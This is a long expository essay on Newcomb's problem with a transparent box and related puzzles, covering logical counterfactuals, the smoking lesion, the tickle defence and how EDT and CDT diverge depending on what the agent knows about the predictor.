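Arbital's predictor is not perfect, so an agent looking at a full box can consider taking both without contradiction. The predictor has been right either in a couple of dozen games or about 99% of the time. If it errs one time in a hundred about every policy, the four policies are worth $990,000, $990,010, $10,010 and $11,000 on average. The response to an empty box now makes a $10 difference to people who would leave box A alone when B is full, since the predictor mistakenly leaves B empty for one in a hundred of them.

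The predictor's record is harder to check than in the original problem, because only the choices of people who see a full box test its predictions. Some people who find B empty protest that they would have taken only B if it had been full, and nobody can show directly that they are wrong. Suppose Ana watches a thousand rounds in which 700 people see a full box and seven of them take both. She knows the predictor was wrong about 1% of the people who saw a full box, but she has seen no test of the other 300 predictions.

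CDT still recommends taking both boxes. EDT does too, because the agent can already see the million, and taking only B would give it no further evidence that the money is there. Arbital uses this to challenge the common view that EDT suits people who are impressed by how rich one-boxers are, since EDT agents also end up with $1,000 here. FDT and its relatives recommend taking only B. Schwarz sides with CDT and EDT, though neither side disputes the payoffs in the table. He accepts that almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million and that most who take both leave with $1,000, but he thinks taking both is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one.

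A full box can also carry information about things other than the agent's character. In a trick that Arbital credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota, she has until the evening to choose, and resolves to take only B if the stock market rises that day and both boxes if it doesn't. If she sees a full box in the morning, she can bet that the market will rise. This requires a predictor that can foresee both the market and her choice. If the market rises on half of all days and she doesn't bet when B is empty, the plan beats always taking only B when knowing that the market will rise is worth more than $999,000 to her. Her act is still open in the morning, as far as she knows, but only because she made it depend on something she didn't know.

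### One option, or several?

Suppose again that the predictor is perfect. If the agent sees a full box, the predictor expected her to take only B, so she will take only B and, if we read the problem literally, has no other option.

In *Reference Post* (2020), Leong calls such a problem *trivial*. The natural answer to "What should she do?" is then "The only thing she can do." By that answer, she should take one box, but we learn nothing from it about how to choose. Any problem that completely specifies both the world and the agent is trivial in the same way. Alternatively, we can take the question to be about a set of counterfactual worlds, one for each act, but we have to add those worlds to the description ourselves.

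Leong thinks both perspectives are legitimate if we don't mix them. He imagines a student with an exam in a week who reasons that whether he will pass has been a fact since the beginning of time, so he may as well go to the beach. If we talk only about what actually happens, the student does one thing and gets one result. If we compare studying with going to the beach, we have to let the result vary too. The student's mistake is to let his act vary while holding the result fixed. Someone who looks at a full box and thinks "The million is there whatever I do" seems to reason the same way. But a causal decision theorist will point out that studying affects exam results, whereas taking box A doesn't affect box B.

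In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (January 2019), Leong proposed recovering the missing options by erasing information. To compare acts, we have to erase what we know about the agent's choice. The full box reveals her choice, so we have to erase that observation too. We also compare how agents have done by the end, whatever they saw, instead of considering only the agent who sees a million. One-boxers see a million and get it, while two-boxers see an empty box and get $1,000, so taking only B is better.

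This isn't quite right as it stands. Leong writes that the reward depends only on whether the agent *ultimately* takes one box or two. But the contrarian ultimately takes one box and gets nothing. What has to vary is her whole policy, including her response to a full box that she may never see. (To say what a two-boxer would do with a full box, Leong relies on inputs that represent impossible situations, as he did with the hitchhiker.)

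Leong turns to policies in a harder example. Suppose anyone who takes only B then chooses between $1,000 and $2,000, while anyone who takes both boxes then chooses between nothing and $10 million. If we erase everything about how the agent decides, taking both is worth either $1,000 or $10,001,000, since some of the agents we are imagining would turn down the $10 million. But if we keep the fact that she maximises utility, she has only one possible course of action and the problem is trivial again. Leong therefore treats the three choices as a single policy. The best policy takes both boxes and then the $10 million, for a total of $10,001,000. The best policy that starts by taking only B gets $1,002,000. We can compare complete policies without knowing that the agent maximises utility, so we can safely erase that fact.

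By November 2019, Leong had decided that talk of erasing could be very misleading. It had always seemed shaky to tell the agent to forget that she had seen a full box. He now described the problem as a conflict between three assumptions:

1. The agent sees a million dollars in B.
2. The million is there only if the predictor predicts that she will take only B in this situation.
3. The predictor is perfect.

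A two-boxer can't satisfy all three, so we have to relax at least one to consider her at all. Leong thinks people usually relax the first, replacing "she sees a full box" with "she sees a full box, or the predictor simulates her seeing one". The consistent cases are then those where the agent really sees a full box and takes only B, and those where she sees an empty box and takes either one box or two.

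In a sense this is the same as erasing the observation. We already knew that the predictor simulates her, so the new assumption is true whatever she really sees. But Leong finds the new version easier to defend as the same problem, because it still includes the full box as something the predictor shows to a simulation.

Relaxing a different assumption can reverse the answer:

| Assumption we relax | If she takes only B on seeing it full | If she takes both on seeing it full |
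|---|---|---|
| She really sees a full box | $1,000,000 | at most $1,000 |
| The million is there only if the predictor expects her to take only B | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| The predictor is perfect | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

In the last two rows, she is still standing in front of a full box when she chooses. (With a fallible predictor, one could instead compare the average payoffs of her policies, which favour taking only B, but that means judging the policies from her position before she looked.) The three assumptions alone don't determine which one to relax. Leong says the usual choice is a matter of social convention, not mathematics.

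Some people go further and say that the agent might herself be the simulation. This would give even a CDT agent a reason to take only B, if she cares about the real agent's money. If she is real, taking both gains her $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking both causes the predictor to leave B empty, which costs the real agent at least $999,000. So taking only B is better whenever her credence that she is the simulation is above 1/1000.

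Leong thinks that people who say this are confused. A predictor may need to simulate only the part of the agent's mind that makes decisions, or may work out her choice by general reasoning, without a simulation. A commenter objected that there is no sharp line between an agent and a simulation of one, so decision theory can't have different rules for each. Leong answered that if he sold you a CD as autographed by Michael Jackson but had forged the autograph, he would have lied to you even if it matched a real one atom for atom. Someone outside the universe with a complete record of events could see who had signed it. This is a good reply for an outside observer, but Leong doesn't claim that the agent herself can tell whether she is the simulation, and a credence of 1/1000 that she is would be low for someone who can't tell.

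### Would a program settle it?

Slepnev, who had found the spurious proofs, thought two-boxers posed no difficulty, because the predictor can simulate a two-boxer, show the simulation a full box and see what happens. He wrote a short Haskell program to show that two-boxing is a consistent outcome, and asked Leong which part of it he disagreed with.

A short program can simulate this problem by treating the agent as a function that takes "full" or "empty" as input and returns an act. The predictor runs the function on "full" and fills B if the result is "only B". The program then runs the function again on the true state of the box and pays out. If the function always returns "both", the predictor leaves B empty, the agent gets $1,000, and no contradiction arises.

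Leong replied that a proof can be valid and still have a false premise, so one also has to show that the program represents the right problem. People usually state the problem as "you see a full box", with no mention of simulations. Leong agreed with Slepnev's reading but didn't want to take it for granted. Slepnev then said they didn't really disagree, since Leong was trying to justify what people already do.

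Slepnev's program still needs justification, because another programmer could treat the full box as a fixed fact, delete every agent who would contradict it, and get an equally precise program with only one possible act. In a separate exchange with Leong, Demski suggested that questions of interpretation should mostly disappear once we specify a problem formally. Leong answered that whoever writes the specification has already chosen an interpretation, and that we can still ask whether it was a good one. The two programs support Leong, because they differ only in what their programmers took "you see" to mean.

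### What holds in every counterfactual

In *Counterfactuals as a matter of Social Convention* (2019), Leong looks at how the wording of a problem guides this choice. Some statements seem to apply to every counterfactual world, some only to the actual one, and some are ambiguous. His first example is a pair of statements about Omega, the usual name for the predictor:

- "Omega is a perfect predictor."
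- "You find out from an infallible source that Omega will predict your choice correctly."

"Omega is a perfect predictor" is naturally read to mean that Omega would be right whatever you chose, although Leong notes that it could strictly be true only of this world. The statement about the infallible source is much more ambiguous. It describes how you learned something, but you may have learned only that Omega is right about the choice you actually make.

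Suppose again that Ana took only B and found the million. If Omega would have been right whatever she chose, she would have got $1,000 by taking both boxes. If instead an infallible source told her only that Omega's prediction was correct, we can consistently imagine that she took both boxes and the prediction was wrong. The source would then have told her something else, and she would have got $1,001,000. In both cases, Ana is equally certain that Omega predicted her actual choice correctly.

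So a description that includes how Ana learned about Omega can support a different counterfactual from one that simply describes Omega as perfect. But how she learned this matters here because it affects what she can justifiably believe. If her source had studied Omega's method and found that it could never fail, she could conclude that Omega would have been right whatever she did. She couldn't conclude that if the source had only compared the prediction with a record of her choice. Once she has settled what to believe about the cases that don't happen, she no longer needs to consider how she learned about Omega.

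*Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, published in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis*, defines an infallible predictor as one that is certainly *actually* correct, which is the narrower reading. It argues that it is irrational to think infallibility makes a difference in Newcomb's problem, and that people think so because of a well-documented cognitive illusion. On this reading, a causal decision theorist can treat certainty as different from 99% only in degree. The contents of the box are fixed, so taking both boxes still gains her $1,000. A hitchhiker who pays fallible drivers but not perfect ones need not be under the same illusion. If a perfect driver is one who would have been right whatever she did, she is responding to a different claim.

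Leong also gives more ordinary examples. "The first box always contains $1,000" seems to cover every counterfactual, while "The first box contains $1,000" might not. A sentence that begins "The game works as follows" probably states rules that hold whatever the player does, because decision problems are normally about winning a game, not changing its rules.

One of Leong's examples applies directly to the transparent box. If someone tells you only that the box in front of you contains $1 million, it is unclear whether this is supposed to hold in every counterfactual. If they first say that it contains either nothing or $1 million, and then that in this case it contains the million, they seem to be telling you that it could have been empty, since otherwise they would have had no reason to mention that possibility. Leong sees this as a criticism of his own erasure approach. The wording may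 already indicate what can vary, leaving nothing to erase, or it may be ambiguous, in which case the problem is to find out what its author meant.

### The Co-operation Game

In *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* (2018), Leong describes a game in which the agent's information determines whether someone else's choice varies with hers. Two players each choose A or B. Each gets 10 if both choose A, and 0 otherwise. Player 1 will in fact choose A. Player 2 hears either that she will inevitably make the same decision as Player 1 or that Player 1 will definitely choose A.

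| What Player 2 hears | If she chooses A | If she chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| "You will make the same decision" | both choose A, and she gets 10 | both choose B, and she gets 0 |
| "Player 1 will choose A" | both choose A, and she gets 10 | only Player 1 chooses A, and she gets 0 |

She chooses A either way, so both messages are true whichever one she hears. The physical situation is also the same, apart from the message. But when she supposes that she chooses B, Player 1's choice changes with hers in the first case and stays fixed in the second. Leong concludes that such counterfactuals are more about the agent's state of knowledge than about the physical state of the universe.

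*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* adds a variation in which both players will choose A whichever message they hear, and each hears a different message. One player then treats the other's choice as fixed, while the second treats the first's choice as tied to her own. If the tie were simply a fact about how the players were connected, it should hold in both directions.

With Leong's payoffs, the message doesn't affect what Player 2 should do, but it can if we change her payoff to 12 for choosing B while Player 1 chooses A. If she hears that they will make the same decision, she compares 10 with 0 and chooses A. If she hears that Player 1 will choose A, she compares 10 with 12 and chooses B. The message she hears is true in both cases.

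This assumes that she reasons as Leong intends. A CDT agent would treat Player 1's choice as fixed even after hearing that the two decisions would match. Choosing B would never leave her worse off and might gain her 2, so she would choose B, and the message would be false. An honest informant could therefore never send it to her. Only certain agents can hear it, just as only certain agents can be in town with a perfect driver.

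One commenter thinks that Leong has described two different games. Game theorists represent a game as a tree that branches at each player's choice. A guarantee that the choices will match removes some of the branches, but we don't notice because we still picture two people who each choose freely. On this view, the message certainly belongs in the description of the problem, but how Player 2 got it may not. If she had worked out for herself that Player 1 was an exact copy of her, she would have the same reason to choose A as if someone had told her that they would decide alike.

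Player 2 might also hear both messages. Then only A is compatible with what she knows, and Leong says the problem is trivial, so there is no need to look for counterfactuals.

Suppose an agent sees that box B is full and knows that the predictor is perfect. If she knew only that the predictor was perfect, she would compare $1,000,000 for taking B alone with $1,000 for taking both boxes. If she knew only that B was full, she would compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000. Since she knows both, the only possible outcome is that she takes B alone and gets $1,000,000. To suppose that she takes both boxes, she has to set aside one of these facts, and the payoff she calculates depends on which one.

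### Which scenarios can we fairly compare?

Leong approaches the same choice differently in *What makes counterfactuals comparable?* (2020). Suppose we test aspirin by giving it to one group and not to another, and most people in the second group have cancer. The aspirin group may well be in less pain, but the comparison isn't fair. Causal decision theorists can similarly object that one-boxers got more money because they had a million dollars in front of them and the two-boxers didn't.

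Leong notes that comparing only scenarios with identical pasts would rule out almost every theory except CDT. But it is awkward to dismiss differences in the past altogether. In the smoking lesion problem, most people think that EDT is wrong to compare smokers with non-smokers, because the smokers are more likely to have the lesion. Leong asks, without answering, why a two-boxer can't object in the same way to a comparison with people whose box was full.

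In a reply to that post, Vojtěch Kovařík proposes calling two scenarios comparable, given a model *M* and a sequence *o* of the agent's observations, if both are possible in *M* and consistent with *o*. If *M* contains a perfect predictor and *o* includes seeing a full box, then taking both boxes isn't comparable with taking only B, because taking both is impossible.

Kovařík recognises that people reason about impossible things all the time, and suggests that they sometimes replace *o* with a different observation sequence and sometimes relax *M*. Leong's erasure replaces *o*, while his later proposal is closer to relaxing *M*, since it allows that a simulation might receive *o*. Kovařík thinks that people often agree about how far to relax a model. Someone who knows that May has 31 days will consider what would follow if it had 30, but will object to a May with 370 days.

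If we replace *o*, we also have to decide which observation to leave out, and we need to select it by its content rather than by when the agent learned it. Suppose that Ana hears the rules and then sees a full box, while Ben sees the full box and then hears the rules. They now have the same relevant beliefs. If we leave out the last thing each of them learned, Ana has only the rules and compares $1,000,000 with $1,000, while Ben has only the full box and compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000. It would be absurd for them to choose differently just because they learned the same things in a different order.

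Kovařík also suspects that much of the dispute is verbal. A typical reader of the forum imagines that a supporter of CDT could think again, decide to take one box, and find a million in it, while a typical supporter of CDT imagines that people like her find the box empty and one-boxers find it full. The two use different models, so they disagree about which scenarios are comparable.

Demski's objection is about who should make the comparison. Leong wants to start with a criterion that an outside evaluator could use to judge whether an agent chose well. Demski thinks it is central to the puzzle that *the agent itself* has to judge. He pictures a decision theorist who has to write a program to fill a hole in a world. The theorist can consider many programs, but whichever one fills the hole faces a world with no holes and may know its own code. It still has to evaluate acts it won't take.

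Demski doesn't think this requires the program to forget anything. A robot's designers give it a list of possible acts, and it can consider each of them even if it can predict what it will do. The hard part is working out the consequences of the acts it won't take. He also thinks "forgetting" could mean so many things that it hardly simplifies the problem. Leong replies that a list of acts doesn't help an outsider evaluate a real agent, since we can fairly criticise an agent for missing an option it never considered. He also says one can't expect much more precision at such an early stage.

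Demski's objection is especially strong when the agent sees a full box. An evaluator can ignore what she saw and compare the four policies in the table. But the agent can see the money, and if we tell her to reason as though she couldn't, she is entitled to ask why. A theorist who wants an interesting problem has a good reason, since the problem would otherwise be trivial, but that isn't obviously a reason for her to give up $1,000.

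### Does convention make good choice arbitrary?

Leong sees why his appeal to convention is puzzling: counterfactuals determine which choices are good, and what makes a choice good surely isn't just a matter of convention. In the discussion with Kovařík, he answers that conventions needn't be arbitrary. People began with the counting numbers and later extended the idea of number to fractions, zero, negative numbers and complex numbers. Each extension was a convention, but people chose it because it was natural. In the same way, we can begin with cases in which the agent is really uncertain what she will do, and extend the idea of a counterfactual from there. Leong expects that we could identify the main features that make people accept something as a valid counterfactual, although different people might weight them differently.

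The comparison with numbers is only partly reassuring. Two mathematicians who disagree about whether to call the square root of −1 a number can still accept all the same theorems, but someone in front of a full box has to take one box or two. If two natural ways of extending counterfactuals lead to opposite choices, knowing that both are natural doesn't help her decide. She can use convention to work out what a puzzle's author probably meant by "perfect predictor", but that is useful only if she is trying to solve the author's puzzle.

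Leong later came to a similar view. In 2022 he wrote that an account based on social convention seemed useful only for describing how people use counterfactuals, not how they should use them. He had begun to look instead at how evolution might have produced the intuitions behind counterfactuals, because he thought two of those intuitions conflict in Newcomb's problem. We want the past to be the same in each scenario, so that the comparison is fair. We also want each scenario to be consistent, so that the prediction matches the act, the box matches the prediction, and each moment follows from the one before. His raw counterfactuals keep each scenario consistent but give up the shared past. He had once thought he had conclusively shown that one should take only B, by showing that this didn't require backwards causation. He now admitted that he had never explained why consistency should matter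 more than a fair comparison.

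## Does it matter why the agent trusts the predictor?

So far, we have treated the predictor's accuracy as a single number, which Ana learned by watching a thousand rounds and Ben learned from a friend. But predictors who use different methods can be right equally often, and what an agent knows about the method can change what she should expect to find in the box.

Suppose that half of all players are type A, and 95% of them take only the opaque box. The other half are type B, and only 5% of them do. The predictor tests each player's type before the game and looks at nothing else. It fills the opaque box for every type A player and leaves it empty for every type B player. With 1,000 players, we would expect this:

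| | Players | Opaque box | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A, takes one box | 475 | full | right |
| Type A, takes both | 25 | full | wrong |
| Type B, takes one box | 25 | empty | wrong |
| Type B, takes both | 475 | empty | right |

This predictor, which we can call the *sorter*, is right 95% of the time about one-boxers and 95% of the time about two-boxers. For an agent who doesn't know her type, EDT gives the usual kind of answer:

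- one-boxing: 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000
- two-boxing: 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000

Suppose she learns that she is type A. Her box is certainly full, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. If she learns that she is type B, one-boxing is worth nothing and two-boxing $1,000. EDT recommends two-boxing in both cases, as CDT did even before she learned her type.

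Like the sorter, a *mind reader* is right 95% of the time, but the mind reader examines each player individually and is equally accurate whatever their type and whatever they choose. An agent who learns that she is type A so has no reason to revise her credences of 0.95 and 0.05, and EDT still recommends one-boxing. A log of right and wrong predictions wouldn't distinguish the sorter from the mind reader unless it also recorded the players' types.

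With the sorter, a strong suspicion about her type isn't enough to change EDT's advice. If she is 99% sure that she is type A, one-boxing is worth about $999,500 and two-boxing about $840,000, because two-boxing would be a reason to think she was type B after all. EDT switches to two-boxing only when her chance of being wrong about her type falls below about one in 19,000. (This assumes that players with her evidence choose in the same proportions as others of their type.)

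Ana and Ben can also get different advice. Neal describes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same prediction about everybody. Suppose either 95% of people one-box or 5% do. The predictor knows which, and fills every box in the first case and none in the second. Either way, the predictor is right about 95% of people.

Ben's friend has checked the evidence and tells him only this much. Ben thinks the boxes are equally likely to be all full or all empty, and he regards himself as a typical player. If he one-boxes, that is evidence that most people do, so his credence that his box is full, given that he one-boxes, is (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $950,000 to him and two-boxing is worth $51,000. Ana has watched a thousand rounds, and either every box was full or every box was empty. She therefore knows what is in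 her box before she chooses, and EDT recommends that she take both.

Someone who thinks an agent's present beliefs are enough to describe the problem can fairly reply that Ana knows more than Ben. But if we say only that both face a predictor who is right 95% of the time, we leave out this important difference.

### Levi's complaint and his urns

The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in 1975 that Newcomb's problem, as usually stated, has no determinate solution. As Neal reports the argument, "the predictor is highly accurate" may mean only that most predictions are right, which implies little about one-boxers if there are few of them. Stalnaker recalled thinking, when he first heard the problem, that almost everyone would take both boxes, so the predictor could be about 90% accurate by predicting two-boxing every time. If 95 players in 100 two-box and the predictor always predicts two-boxing,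 it is right 95% of the time, but no one-boxer finds a million. EDT would then value one-boxing at $0 and two-boxing at $1,000.

Neal responds by requiring the predictor to be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, which he thinks is the natural reading. This rules out Stalnaker's predictor, but the sorter and the mind reader both meet the requirement, so the agent could still be facing either one.

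In 1982 Levi described what he called "the pseudo Newcomb problem", which Johnson quotes in *Newcomb's Paradox* (2025). A demon has drawn one opaque box at random from each of two urns. In urn 1, 10 boxes in 100 contain a million dollars and the rest are empty. In urn 2, 90 boxes in 100 contain a million. The agent can take either the box from urn 1 and a transparent box holding $1,000, or only the box from urn 2.

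Taking two boxes has an expected value of 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $101,000, and taking one has an expected value of $900,000. EDT gives the same figures for Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor. But here CDT also recommends taking one box, because her choice determines which box she gets, even though the demon drew both in advance. There is an 81% chance that the box from urn 2 is full and the one from urn 1 is empty, and in that case taking two boxes costs her $999,000.

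So an agent who had seen only a list of choices and winnings couldn't apply CDT, because she wouldn't know whether the frequencies came from a predictor or from the urns. Evidence about the process can change CDT's advice even when the game does involve a predictor. Neal argues that near-perfect accuracy would require a predictor to simulate players' thoughts. An agent who trusts the predictor because she thinks it does this may suspect that she is the simulation, which, as we have seen, can give a CDT agent a reason to one-box.

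### What the player knows about herself

The sorter is a simple case of a method that Neal thinks someone with enough money and few scruples could really use. The predictor divides people into categories, finds out how often each category one-boxes, and predicts accordingly. Neal points out that the predictor would first need to deceive some people. To find out how people choose when they trust an accurate predictor, it has to convince a test group that it is already accurate, perhaps by bribing people to pose as satisfied past players. If the test group's choices would not allow the accuracy it claimed, it tries again and claims a lower accuracy.

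A later player who relies on the genuine record may have the same credences as someone in the test group who believed the bribed witnesses. If so, each theory recommends the same choice to both.

Neal considers a player who knows how the predictor treats each category. She must not also know her own category, or she is like the agent who has learned that she is type A. She will probably know it if the categories depend on age or place of birth, but not if they depend on brain volume or a gene variant.

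Neal uses this to criticise the game show that Viger and colleagues describe. Cassandra asked the philosophy student only about her studies, and the student has just heard her classmates scoff at a one-boxer. The student can infer that philosophy students usually two-box, that Cassandra knows this, and that the box is empty. Under EDT, she should therefore take both boxes. Neal repairs the story by making the student a former military intelligence officer who has just begun her studies and hasn't heard what other students think. Now her inclination could be evidence about philosophy students, and so about the box. But if she thinks her background makes her unusual, she may doubt that Cassandra's 99% record applies to her.

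A player may also know her category without knowing how people in it choose. Neal works out what she should believe about a predictor who uses two categories and is right 70% of the time. If the categories are the same size and she has no more reason to expect one-boxing from one than from the other, her credence that the prediction is right stays at exactly 0.7, whichever act she performs. If one category contains 80% of people and she starts with uniform priors about both, her credence should be about 0.72 in the larger category and 0.63 in the smaller.

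Stronger opinions about the categories can make more difference. With one of Neal's priors, a player in the smaller category should have a credence of 0.769 that the predictor is right if she one-boxes, but only 0.287 if she two-boxes. Under EDT, she should still one-box, because one-boxing has an expected value of $769,000 and two-boxing has an expected value of 0.713 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $714,000.

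People can also trust a record that somebody invented. Neal discusses an experiment in which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. Box B might contain 250 points, and the other box contained 20. The participants heard that 92% of people who took only box B had found the points, compared with 17% of those who took both. There was no such program, but 65% of the participants took only box B.

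Arif Ahmed suggests that the participants may have thought the program detected their initial inclinations. If so, they could notice those inclinations themselves, and EDT would recommend taking both boxes. Neal sees little reason to think they believed this. But the disagreement between Ahmed and Neal shows that to tell what EDT recommended to the participants, we need to know how they thought the program worked, as well as the percentages.

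### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Ahmed's suggestion is an instance of the *tickle defence* of EDT, which philosophers developed in response to cases like the smoking lesion. In that case, Susan would enjoy smoking, but a simple application of EDT implies that she shouldn't, because smoking would be evidence that she has a lesion that causes cancer. Nearly everyone thinks this is bad advice.

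According to the tickle defence, a careful EDT agent would smoke. If the lesion leads people to smoke by making them crave cigarettes, Susan can notice whether she has the craving (the "tickle"). If she does, she already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking would give her no more. The same thing happens when the agent facing the sorter learns her type.

Ellery Eells argued that rational agents always have something like a tickle to go on. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains how this applies to Newcomb's problem:

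1. Something about the agent must have caused both the prediction and her choice.
2. If she is rational, it can influence her choice only by influencing her beliefs and desires.
3. She knows what her beliefs and desires are.
4. Once she takes them into account, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction.

EDT therefore recommends two-boxing. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, made a similar argument based on the agent's beliefs and desires at the end of deliberation.

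The second step rules out a lesion that affects which decision theory a person follows. Ahmed thinks this is right for the smoking lesion, because any realistic lesion would also lead people to smoke if they had never heard of the statistics, and EDT and CDT agree about what those people should do. Neal replies that we can imagine a society in which everybody knows the statistics and has an equally strong desire to smoke. The only remaining explanation for the correlation might then be that people with the lesion tend to reason as CDT recommends. Neal thinks that Susan should still smoke in this case, because she knows that her choice doesn't affect her health.

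Eells ruled out such a lesion for a different reason. He argued that rational agents would all use the correct decision rule, so the lesion couldn't make them use different ones. Neal answers that this argument requires everyone to have avoided mistakes, not merely to be trying to be rational. The debate about Newcomb's problem suggests that many careful people have been wrong about decision theory for decades, whichever side is right.

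### Can the statistics describe EDT agents?

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski raises the same difficulty for EDT agents as the one he raises for CDT agents, discussed earlier. If everyone follows EDT and EDT recommends against smoking, then nobody smokes, whether or not they have the lesion, so the statistics that were supposed to mislead EDT agents could never have arisen.

Leong accepts this for a population of only EDT agents. But in *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems*, he adds that on the external view we can use EDT to assess people who don't follow it, and who may smoke more if they have the lesion. This makes the statistics possible, but an EDT agent inside the problem still has to decide whether they apply to her. If they came from people who smoked on impulse, it is doubtful that her own considered choice would be the same evidence about her health.

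Demski tries to construct a version in which all the agents follow EDT. In a population of robots, half love smoking and value it at +10, and the rest value it at −1 because of the expense. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers and destroys all of them, whether or not they smoke. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. The part of a robot that forms beliefs doesn't know what the robot values, although the part that makes decisions uses those values. Robots can't observe their own calculations either, so they can't use the tickle defence.

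Each robot also occasionally acts at random, so some smoke by accident. Smoke-lovers can't all deliberately give up smoking, because then smoking would no longer be evidence of anything and they would have no reason not to smoke. They can't all smoke either, because then smoking would be strong evidence of being a smoke-lover, which is very bad news. A commenter worked out the smoking rate that makes the two options equally good for smoke-lovers. If robots who don't love smoking smoke once in a thousand opportunities, smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 times in a thousand. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover, so for a smoke-lover smoking is worth 0.6 × (−90) + 0.4 × 10 = −50, and not smoking is worth 0.5 × (−100) = −50.

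So smoke-lovers almost never smoke, although smoking wouldn't put them in any more danger. Under CDT, they would smoke. Demski suggests that an ideal agent, able to account for everything that influences its decision, would make the same choice under EDT and CDT. On this view, CDT helps non-ideal agents by ignoring correlations that such self-knowledge would remove.

Demski admits that these robots are badly designed, but thinks people may also be ignorant of their own values. Another commenter objects that the example is unfair to EDT. When a smoke-lover considers the possibility that it is not a smoke-lover, it still counts smoking as worth +10, so it uses information about itself in one part of the calculation and ignores it in another. The commenter also changes the payoffs so that smoking is worth +10 to a smoke-lover if the hunter will destroy it and −90 if not, while not smoking is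 worth 0. EDT then recommends smoking, because only a smoke-lover would do it, and the smoke-lover gets +10. CDT gives each possibility a credence of 1/2, values smoking at −40, and recommends against it. So lack of self-knowledge doesn't always count in CDT's favour, although a third commenter thinks CDT is right here, given what the robot is supposed to know.

### How far self-knowledge can go

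Even an agent who can observe her own beliefs and desires may not learn enough from them for the tickle defence to work. Huttegger describes a model in which Brian Skyrms tested the defence. The agent begins with some credence that she will two-box, and keeps adjusting it towards whichever act EDT currently values more. She also has a credence that the box is full given that she one-boxes, and another given that she two-boxes. Skyrms assumed that these two conditional credences would converge as she became certain of either act.

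With the usual payoffs, EDT favours one-boxing when the gap is more than 0.001 and two-boxing when it is less. While the agent is undecided, the gap is large, so she moves towards one-boxing. But if she became too certain that she would one-box, the gap would fall below 0.001 and she would start to move back towards two-boxing. She ends up where the gap is exactly 0.001, almost sure that she will one-box but, as Skyrms put it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She settles on two-boxing only if she starts out nearly certain that she will two-box.

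Huttegger thinks that Skyrms's agent stops reflecting too soon. She stops when the two acts seem equally good, but her choice would still give her evidence about the box, so she has a reason to continue. In Huttegger's model, this evidence keeps getting weaker as she reflects, even if she hasn't made up her mind. She may lean towards one-boxing for a while, but she always ends up certain that she will two-box.

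He doesn't claim that this must happen to every agent. An agent might believe that the predictor knows something about how she decides that she could never discover by reflecting. On his account, she would then doubt that her choice depended only on her beliefs, her values and the decision rule she thinks correct. Huttegger says an agent acts with "integrity" when her choice does depend only on these three things. So the tickle defence can work against the sorter, if reflection reveals the agent's type, but not against a mind reader whose accuracy is independent of everything she can find out.

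David Lewis accepted that the defence works for a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge, but thought that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. They may be unsure how strong their desires are, or something else may influence their choices. Huttegger answers that we should compare the best versions of EDT and CDT, and that someone who doesn't know her own beliefs and desires can't apply either properly. But this standard is demanding for EDT, since the agent in the sorter example still one-boxed when she was 99% certain of her type. CDT's advice in Newcomb's problem doesn't depend on how well the agent knows herself.

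People also don't always do what they have decided to do. In *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, Armendt (1988) uses Bas van Fraassen's example of two similar prisoners, each of whom must confess or stay silent. If both confess, each goes to prison for five years. If neither confesses, each goes for one year. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten years. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does.

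Suppose a prisoner knows his own beliefs and desires so well that his *decision* gives him no evidence about what the other will do. Suppose also that each prisoner has a small chance of slipping and doing the opposite of what he decided, and that when one slips, the other nearly always does too. If both have decided to confess, then a prisoner who finds himself staying silent must have slipped, so the other has probably stayed silent as well. Silence is therefore evidence of one year in prison and confession is evidence of five, so EDT ranks silence higher. Self-knowledge can't prevent this, because the slips don't result from the prisoner's beliefs, desires or deliberation.

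Eells and Elliott Sober replied that a rational agent should think of slips as random with respect to the outcome. If someone thinks his act will match the other prisoner's whatever he decides, deciding has little point. They argued that the less random slips are, the less EDT's mistakes matter, because the problem is less suitable for decision theory.

Armendt agrees that deciding would be pointless if the act were inevitable. But the slips can be rare, and then the prisoner's decision still makes a great difference to what he does. Even if suitability for decision theory comes in degrees, Armendt says, EDT would still give bad advice in problems that are suitable to a considerable degree. This seems right if EDT has to rank acts. A defender could use it to rank decisions instead, since we granted that the prisoner's decision gives him no evidence about the other's, but then the description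 of the problem would have to distinguish deciding to confess from confessing.

### When the predictor has all the player's data

A mathematical model can clarify how much the predictor has to know that the agent doesn't. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, considers a predictor that has all the agent's data and more. Both start with the same prior and update by Bayes' rule. The predictor uses its larger data set to calculate a probability ω that the agent will one-box, then flips a biased coin to fill the opaque box with probability ω.

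The player doesn't know ω. Her own credence that she will one-box is *p*, which Hoang requires to be strictly between 0 and 1 so that neither act has a probability of zero. She expects ω to equal *p* on average, because she would adopt the predictor's figure if she knew it was higher or lower than hers. But it matters how far she expects ω to differ from *p*, which Hoang measures by the variance of ω, written σ².

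For any given value of ω, she one-boxes with probability ω and, independently, the box is full with probability ω. The probability of both is therefore the average of ω², which is *p*² + σ². Dividing by *p* gives her credence that the box is full given that she one-boxes, and a similar calculation covers two-boxing:

- P(full | one-box) = *p* + σ²/*p*
- P(full | two-box) = *p* − σ²/(1 − *p*)

The difference between these is σ²/(*p*(1 − *p*)). If the transparent box holds *r* and a full opaque box holds *R*, one-boxing is at least as good exactly when

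*r*/*R* ≤ σ²/(*p*(1 − *p*)).

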